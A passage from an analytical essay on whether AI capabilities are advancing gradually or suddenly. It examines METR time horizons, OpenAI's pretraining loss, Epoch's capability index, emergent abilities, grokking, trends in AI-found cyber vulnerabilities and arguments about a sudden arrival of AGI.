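The constant β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR can also read an 80 per cent horizon from the same curve, and it can be far shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent and only 1 hour at 80 per cent. Those figures imply a β of about 0.5, which makes the curve very shallow. If the model's success rate on 14-hour tasks rose from 50 to 59 per cent and its curve kept the same slope, its horizon would double.

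The time horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. METR originally estimated that it had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but for models released since 2023 it was about 131 days, or 4.3 months. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate and about sevenfold at the faster one.

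These figures have wide margins of error, as METR acknowledges. Only 31 tasks in the set take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just 5 of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The trend also shifts somewhat with the choice of tasks. The longest task takes about 30 hours, so the test can't properly measure a model whose horizon is beyond that. Todd inferred from other scores that Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, would have a horizon of around 40 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) noted that measuring such abilities is getting harder.

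Growth rates seem more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A constant error would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR had recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

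Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time a person needs, without assuming that equal multiples of that time are equally hard. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

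Models pass through this easy stretch quickly, which could make steady improvement look like a burst. But the stretch cannot explain the whole acceleration. The best models had left it by early 2025, and over the next year the horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 14 hours, doubling roughly every 12 weeks. The exact pace is uncertain because the two figures come from different versions of the task set, but growth did not slow where Fithian's result suggests it should have.

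### Predicting the next word

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning and other methods then teach it to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's own record of pretraining loss, which developers rarely share.

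Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a test document, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after reading everything before it. A probability of 50 per cent gives 0.69, and 90 per cent gives 0.11. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

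OpenAI has measured pretraining loss on its own unpublished code for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two line segments to these results for METR, leaving out an even newer internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

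If those lines are right, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to mid-November 2026, compared with about 0.07 in roughly the previous three years. By then OpenAI was more than four and a half years ahead of its old trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores changed little before the break. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. A chart of record scores would therefore have a step at GPT-4.5, more than a year of little change, and then a steep fall.

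In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, attributes the steep part to OpenAI catching up. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused computing power for a few quick increases in scale. This is consistent with an earlier comment by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the fast rate should fade when the backlog runs out. Nine months of data from one company cannot rule that out, and the record starts too late to show whether loss was falling faster before 2022.

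The measurement also has weaknesses. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token covers more text, there is more to predict, so loss per token can go up even when the model is no worse. This could have hidden real progress in the flat years. The test set is small, too. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts it himself. Because the test text is all code, a developer could also lower the loss just by adding more code to the training data.

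In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows loss falling over time at both companies. But each company uses its own test data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

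### Why loss and the ECI sped up at different times

The ECI began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. That loss doesn't reflect anything done to a model after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gap equals about 19 months of progress.

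It is harder to explain why the ECI did not rise sharply above its trend when loss began to fall steeply in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, so better prediction need not lead directly to better scores. METR describes this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

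The gap might also come from how the ECI works. People design new benchmarks to be hard but not impossible for current models. If the new tests cover a different range of difficulty from the old ones, the index can stretch or compress real progress. The formula corrects for this only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve, which is doubtful.

### How far the latest models are above trend

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave it a record ECI of 174. Later that month, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Comparing these scores with Epoch's trend for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, shows how surprising they were. The ECI already behaves like a logarithm, so the discontinuity formula reduces to a score's distance above the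 trend divided by the trend's yearly gain.

The trend predicts 167.9 for 9 November and rises by 14.2 points a year. For Claude Fable 5.2, the formula gives (174 − 167.9) ÷ 14.2, which is 0.43 years, or just over five months. The other rows use the same method. GPT-6 Astra's row is approximate because it uses a mid-September date. GPT-6.2 Astra's row uses 17 November, the date Epoch reported its score.

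| Model | Date | ECI | Trend | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about 166 | about 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 5.2 |
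| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 174 | 168.2 | 4.9 |

Five months ahead of trend is tiny by the standard that AI Impacts applied to ships and explosives. A moderate discontinuity starts at ten years, which would have required an ECI of about 310. Claude Fable 5.2 is only a little over four years ahead even of the old trend for non-reasoning models, extended to November 2026.

Five months is a large gap for the ECI, since all 13 records that Epoch used to fit the trend were within about two months of it. Epoch calculated a range that should contain 90 per cent of new records if the trend continues, and 174 is at its upper edge. One such score could be luck, but two from different companies within a couple of weeks, after a September record that was also above the trend, are harder to dismiss. Caution is still needed because scores for recent models are uncertain by about three points either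 way, and the two 174s come from a later edition of the index than the trend does.

### Jumps in level or changes in rate

The first reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster rate of progress. On the day OpenAI released them, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The new line also rose about 8 points a year faster, so after about seven months the faster rate had added as much as the jump. By November 2026 it had added about 17 points, more than three times as much as the jump.

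The speed-up of 2026 is harder to classify. The ECI record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year and nearly double the trend. That could be the start of a steeper trend, but part of the autumn's rise only made up for a slow summer. No model beat Claude Fable 5 in July or the first half of August, by which time the record was two points behind trend. A few more records would show whether this was a one-time jump, with new models staying about five months ahead of the old trend, or a faster rate of progress, with that lead continuing to grow.

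Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, gives an earlier date. METR estimated that progress on it had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thinks AI's help with research probably drove much of this gain, but it has no decisive evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores also fit a substantial jump when Claude Mythos arrived, combined with a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but not against this combination.

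Progress looks much less dramatic when each company is measured separately. A 2026 comment by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, then sped up by about the same factor of two. Each company may therefore have doubled its speed once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, with Anthropic about a year later, rather than the whole field doubling its speed twice. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster before its speed-up, it was also slightly faster afterwards, and it overtook OpenAI.

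Todd found that, on Anthropic's own index, Claude Mythos made about six months of progress in two months. But when outside analysts converted the same scores to Epoch's scale, Mythos was close to the industry-wide trend. A company that has fallen behind can rise far above its own trend just by catching up with the industry. Todd also thought an unusually large training run might explain the result, which would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster.

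The clearest finding from the ECI is one lasting change in the rate of progress, which began in 2024 with a modest jump. A second change in 2026 is likely but not yet certain. Nothing so far resembles the jumps in the history of technology that made a century's worth of progress at once.

### How the scale changes the shape

Whether a curve is straight, exponential or explosive depends partly on the units on its vertical axis. In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead over an opponent has odds of 10 to 1 of winning (leaving draws aside), and a player with an 800-point lead has odds of 100 to 1. If a player gains 100 points every year, their rating rises in a straight line, while their odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year. Both descriptions are correct, and neither measures how much better the player is at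 chess in an absolute sense.

The ECI formula has the same structure. The odds of success, e^(a × (C − D)), are the expected score divided by the expected share of wrong answers, so a steady rise of 14 points a year makes the odds on every benchmark grow exponentially. If the ECI itself grew exponentially, the odds would grow as a double exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every future test result while one calls the growth exponential and the other calls it super-exponential.

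A time horizon, unlike an Elo rating, can go to infinity after only a finite improvement in the AI. Suppose a task is a chain of one-minute steps, and the AI fails if it gets any step wrong. With a 1 per cent chance of failure per step, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps, so its horizon is 69 minutes.

| Failure rate per one-minute step | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour 9 minutes |
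| 0.5% | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| 0.1% | 11 hours 33 minutes |
| 0.01% | 115 hours 31 minutes |
| 0% | infinite |

If the failure rate per step fell from 1 per cent by a tenth of a percentage point every quarter, the time horizon would take five quarters to double. It would grow fivefold in the next four quarters and become infinite in the one after that. The graph would be a hyperbola heading for a singularity, even though the failure rate had only fallen steadily to zero. Real tasks aren't chains of equal steps, and an AI that can notice and correct its errors doesn't need to get every step right. Even so, explosive growth in time horizons would be weak evidence of explosive growth in anything else.

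Tests with a maximum score distort progress in a different way. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. These scores make it look as if AI went from almost no ability in research-level mathematics to near perfection in 14 months.

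Steady progress could produce those two scores. The odds of solving a problem rose 770-fold, from about 1:19 to about 41:1. The table shows what the scores would have been if the odds had grown by the same percentage every month, including the year before the test existed. Only the scores for July 2025 and September 2026 were measured.

| Date | Score if the odds grew steadily |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 0.02% |
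| January 2025 | 0.3% |
| July 2025 | 5% |
| October 2025 | 18% |
| January 2026 | 48% |
| April 2026 | 79% |
| July 2026 | 94% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% |

The score barely moves for a year, gains 61 percentage points in six months from October to April, then levels off, though nothing about the underlying progress has changed. (A pass-or-fail test can make an ability seem to appear abruptly during a model's training for a similar reason.) On the ECI, the record rose from 147.5 to 169 over the same 14 months. That rise would usually take about 18 months, so AI improved somewhat faster than normal, but far less suddenly than the Tier 4 scores suggest.

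## How gradual improvement can produce a sudden ability

An AI can go from nearly always failing a long task to nearly always completing it while improving only slightly at each step. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the reliability per step raised to the power of 100. An AI that is 95 per cent reliable at each step would then complete the task 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent at 99 per cent reliability and 90 per cent at 99.9 per cent.

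| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who only looked at whether the AI finished the 100-step task would think it useless at 95 per cent reliability per step and dependable at 99.9 per cent. That gain is less than five percentage points, but it requires mistakes to become 50 times rarer.

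On any long task, raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent requires mistakes to become about 22 times rarer, so the error rate must halve about four and a half times. If it halves every year, the rise takes about four and a half years, which few people would call sudden. If it halves every three months, the rise takes just over a year. Early reductions in the error rate barely show in the success rate, but the speed of the eventual rise depends on how fast the error rate is falling.

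An AI that learns to check its own work can improve much faster. If it makes a mistake in 5 per cent of steps but fixes four out of five, only 1 per cent of steps end up wrong. Its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 0.6 to 37 per cent, even though its first attempts are no better.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

The best-known reports of sudden abilities compared language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

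One of the tests combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Even the largest GPT-3 failed another test, Word in Context, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, later succeeded.

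These jumps were abrupt relative to model size, not time, and the sizes tested were far apart. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition as 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The last jump covers a 13-fold increase in size with no measurement in between. The size required also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance and much larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not.

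Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring created many of the jumps. Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the 100-step task:

accuracy ≈ p^L

Here p is the chance of getting each token right, and L is the number of tokens in the answer. If p rises smoothly with model size, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

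To test this, they had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same answers in two ways. For answers four or five digits long, accuracy, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, jumped as the models got larger. Token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must change, add or remove to correct the answer, improved smoothly. They also gave the models more questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed to score zero, did better than chance.

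Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many reported jumps. Over 92 per cent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of 39 metrics. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as the most likely, and nothing otherwise. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, its jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps through the choice of metric. An image-recognition network that improves smoothly with size appears to gain an ability suddenly if it gets credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

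They did not conclude that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that the earlier reports might be artefacts.

### What the choice of metric does not explain

A smooth metric can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4,237 + 5,487, which is 9,724. An answer of 2,724 is only one edit away from correct but wrong by 7,000, so a smooth fall in edit distance doesn't prove that the model's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also note that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, showed jumps even with partial credit. In another study they review, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, jumps on MMLU persisted under the Brier score. But an analysis they describe, of two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

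All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right person. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compares such tasks to a combination lock. If an AI gradually gets better at each of ten digits, its chance of getting all ten right seems to jump. Ng concludes that harmful abilities will also grow gradually and leave plenty of time to spot problems. But people can only spot the problems early if somebody is measuring the individual digits. The harm itself could still start suddenly, because the lock doesn't open until every digit is right.

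A third explanation is that which models learn a skill depends on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports on hundreds of small models trained to add. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines things like their starting weights. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had seen in training and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The models still split into two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

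Developers usually train only one model of each size because of the cost, so a jump on their chart may partly reflect which models happened to succeed. Each model's success or failure is real, but the size at which success first appears is partly due to chance.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these jumps to changes in a model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. In Pythia, a family of small language models, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at random points in training, though earlier on average in larger models. The researchers took a checkpoint from just before the jump and gave 16 of its components the attention patterns they had just after it. This produced most of the missing ability, so most of what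 the model needed was already in place before the jump.

### Grokking

A model can also acquire an ability long after it seems to have stopped learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on simple mathematical tasks. Some networks first memorised the training examples, then much later began to solve examples they had never seen. One network had a perfect score on its training examples after about 1,000 steps of training, but its score on new examples stayed near zero until about 100,000 steps. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

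Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network during the flat period. Their network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: 9 plus 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. It did this by turning each number into an angle and combining the angles with trigonometric identities such as

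cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They found three continuous phases. The network memorised the examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. Its score on new examples rose sharply only around the last phase, when most of the general method already existed.

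*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes one explanation for the order of events. Training often includes weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller. A general method can produce the same answers with smaller weights than memorising many examples requires, so weight decay slowly favours the general method.

This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can follow a gradual change inside a model. It is much less useful for prediction, because researchers usually have to study the finished mechanism before they know what to look for in earlier checkpoints. Grokking also depends on how the network is trained. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) caused it in networks that learn from images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks.

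### Sudden learning in large models

Grokking also occurs in large language models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, found that models started to generalise from different groups of training data at different times. Many such transitions can add up to a smooth average.

Reinforcement learning has produced a more dramatic jump. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented a programming notation for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions before. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

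Rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing, because the model produced none. So the researchers first gave it partial credit for each test its program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

Each training step normally included 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the model has on average less than one success per step to learn from, compared with about 77 at 10 per cent. As the model succeeds more often, it has more successes to learn from, which raises its success rate further. Progress can therefore be extremely slow until it suddenly becomes very fast.

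Reinforcement learning doesn't always work in jumps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines a mathematical analysis of a simple model with experiments such as training models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the problems ranged smoothly from easy to hard, each level prepared the model for the next, and progress was steady. Large gaps in difficulty led to long plateaus followed by jumps, or to no progress at all. Sudden gains therefore seem most likely for skills that have no slightly easier version to practise on.

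Whether anyone can predict these transitions depends on what they can measure beforehand. In one study that Berti and colleagues review, models stayed near chance on several tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, regardless of model size. But in another, two versions of the same model had almost identical loss in a new language, yet one scored up to seven percentage points higher on tests.

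More testing can reveal an ability while it is still too unreliable to use. An AI that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90 per cent of the time, but 5,000 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. Forecasters can then track the ability as it improves, but only if they have thought to test for it.

### From test scores to use

People adopt a system when it becomes better or cheaper than the alternative, so a small improvement can have a large effect on its use. Suppose a worker does a task for $50. An AI does it for $5, but each failure costs $1,000 to fix. If the AI fails 5 per cent of the time, it costs $55 per task on average and a company should keep the worker. If it fails 4 per cent of the time, it costs $45 and the company should switch. Aircraft passed a similar threshold in 1919, when their range became long enough to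 cross the Atlantic.

But companies have different thresholds. One that loses $10,000 per failure needs a failure rate below 0.45 per cent. So each company may switch suddenly while use across the economy rises over several years.

### Software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software on its own. The company gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, including up to $100 million of free use, so they could secure their software before attackers had similar models.

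Reports of serious vulnerabilities, meaning those rated high or critical in severity, then rose steeply. The table uses data from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which counts publicly recorded vulnerabilities from all reporting organisations.

| Month | Serious vulnerabilities | Compared with the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 | 1.0 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 | 1.2 |
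| March 2026 | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 1.6 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 2.5 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 4.3 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | 5.2 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 4.9 |

The monthly total did not leap all at once in April, but more than tripled over the next six months, then dipped slightly. Some of that delay would be expected even if the AI's ability had jumped, because the data record when organisations published a vulnerability, not when they found it, and people have to check each report and usually write a fix before publishing. Anthropic's partners had started using the model before the announcement, which may have contributed to the high figure for March.

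The rise was larger among major software producers. For 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities in July, roughly five times the monthly record before the announcement. Among all organisations, July's total was about 2.4 times the highest monthly figure of 2025.

It is hard to know how much of this rise Mythos caused. Companies were suddenly spending far more on looking for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI also released capable models in April and May. Poleg notes in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that the rise at twenty large vendors was already under way in February. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes that model as a notable jump in cyber ability.

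Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, which the announcement had treated together. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index similar to the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is a large lead in this field, but far short of even a moderate discontinuity.

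Exploits often work like a combination lock, because an attacker has to chain several weaknesses together and gains nothing from an incomplete chain. In Cooling Tower, a simulated attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model in none. This does not prove the ability is new, since a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about a third of the time. The tests also had limits. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems, and it planned further tests on well-defended ones.

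Epoch found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding vulnerabilities. No benchmark for this was still hard enough to separate the best models, and a security company had shown that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily checked software on which developers had already used other AI tools.

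Its clearer advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. This can matter as much as finding more flaws. If each report takes an hour to check, finding a real vulnerability takes an average of 20 hours when one report in 20 is real, but only two hours when half are. A tool can therefore become worth using on a large scale even if it finds no flaws that earlier tools would have missed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early users who still had to direct the models and check their results.

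Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, judged that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that AI had crossed a threshold at which its cyber abilities became frightening. Both judgements can be true, since ability a few months ahead of schedule, together with fewer false alarms and a great deal of money, was enough to change software companies' behaviour within months.

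### From separate abilities to AGI

Suppose AGI requires 1,000 separate abilities and AI acquires each of them overnight. If the dates are spread evenly over ten years, AI gains about eight abilities a month and the total rises almost steadily. But if 600 of the abilities depend on a single missing ingredient that arrives halfway through, and the other 400 are still spread evenly, the total jumps from 200 to 800 in a day. Sudden individual abilities are therefore weak evidence for a sudden AGI, because the size of the jump depends on how many abilities share a threshold.

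So far the thresholds seem to be spread out. Different kinds of knowledge generalise at different times in training, and broad measures such as the ECI have risen fairly smoothly while individual test scores have jumped.

Nearly all long tasks depend on reliability, but they don't share a single threshold, because longer tasks need more of it. As reliability improves, AI systems can therefore complete progressively longer tasks, as in METR's time-horizon measurements, rather than becoming able to do all of them at once.

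The definition of AGI is all-or-nothing, so a system with 999 of the 1,000 required abilities doesn't qualify. AGI arrives when a system gains the last ability, and that system may be barely different from the one before it. Little will change that day if the last ability is minor, but a small technical advance could have enormous effects if the lack of that ability had been preventing people from using most of the others.

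## Whether one missing idea could bring AGI suddenly

AGI could arrive suddenly if most of the abilities AI still lacks depend on the same missing idea. The table gives five arguments for expecting something like this. AI Impacts reviewed versions of all five and found none convincing, but still considered the question open.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Humans differ little from other apes biologically but enormously in achievement. AI may develop in a similar way. | A small technical change could greatly increase what AI can achieve. |
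| One algorithm | General intelligence may rest on one simple method. People discover simple methods in one or a few steps. | Finding the method would bring most of the gain at once. |
| Last part | AGI needs several parts that do little without each other. All but one may already exist. | Adding the last part would make the rest work. |
| Chip overhang | Developers will already own huge numbers of chips when someone finds a better method. | The new method could run at full scale almost immediately. |
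| Uneven skills | To replace people, AI has to match them even at what they do best. By then it will be far better than them at other things. | The first AI that can replace people will greatly exceed them in many ways. |

### Replies to the five arguments

Yudkowsky relies heavily on the example of human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at making stone axes and outwitting rivals, and those brains could also design nuclear reactors.

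Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at it could go unused for millions of years. The essay compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department, so its sales jump from almost nothing to millions when it finally hires one. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they shouldn't miss such easy improvements. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them share inventions.

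This reply is strongest for abilities that developers can easily measure, such as mathematics and programming. If a broad ability is hard to test, they might neglect it for years, as evolution did.

AI Impacts counters the one-algorithm argument by pointing out that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Some researchers also suspect that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is already the one algorithm. If so, developers mostly need more chips and refinements, which would normally bring gradual progress.

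The last-part argument fits some technologies well. Half a word processor is useless, and so is an aeroplane that can almost take off. But people can often supply what a machine lacks. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work while a professor solves the few problems they can't. Similarly, an AI that is bad at planning can be very useful to someone who plans for it. This doesn't work when the missing part has to operate faster than a person can follow.

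The same reply applies to much of the uneven-skills argument. A self-driving car that is safe enough to replace a driver might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. Navigation will not improve as suddenly, because human drivers already use computers for it. People can use many of a machine's strengths before it can replace them, but they can't use its reaction speed while doing the steering themselves.

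Searching for a good AI design takes much more compute than training one system, which takes more than running it. The chip argument is that whoever finds the design will therefore have enough chips to run a great many copies. AI Impacts replies that those copies would replace software that was only slightly worse. Spare chips can make a jump in progress larger, but they can't cause one on their own.

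### A few large ideas or many small ones

The argument that one algorithm could bring AGI suddenly would be more plausible if past progress had come from a few large ideas. Researchers can test this by measuring how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same performance. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, credited five developments, including better ways to train deep networks and automated searches for good designs. If all five had contributed equally, each would have cut the compute needed by slightly more than half.

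Progress in language models looks more uneven. According to an earlier estimate, they became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, though multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

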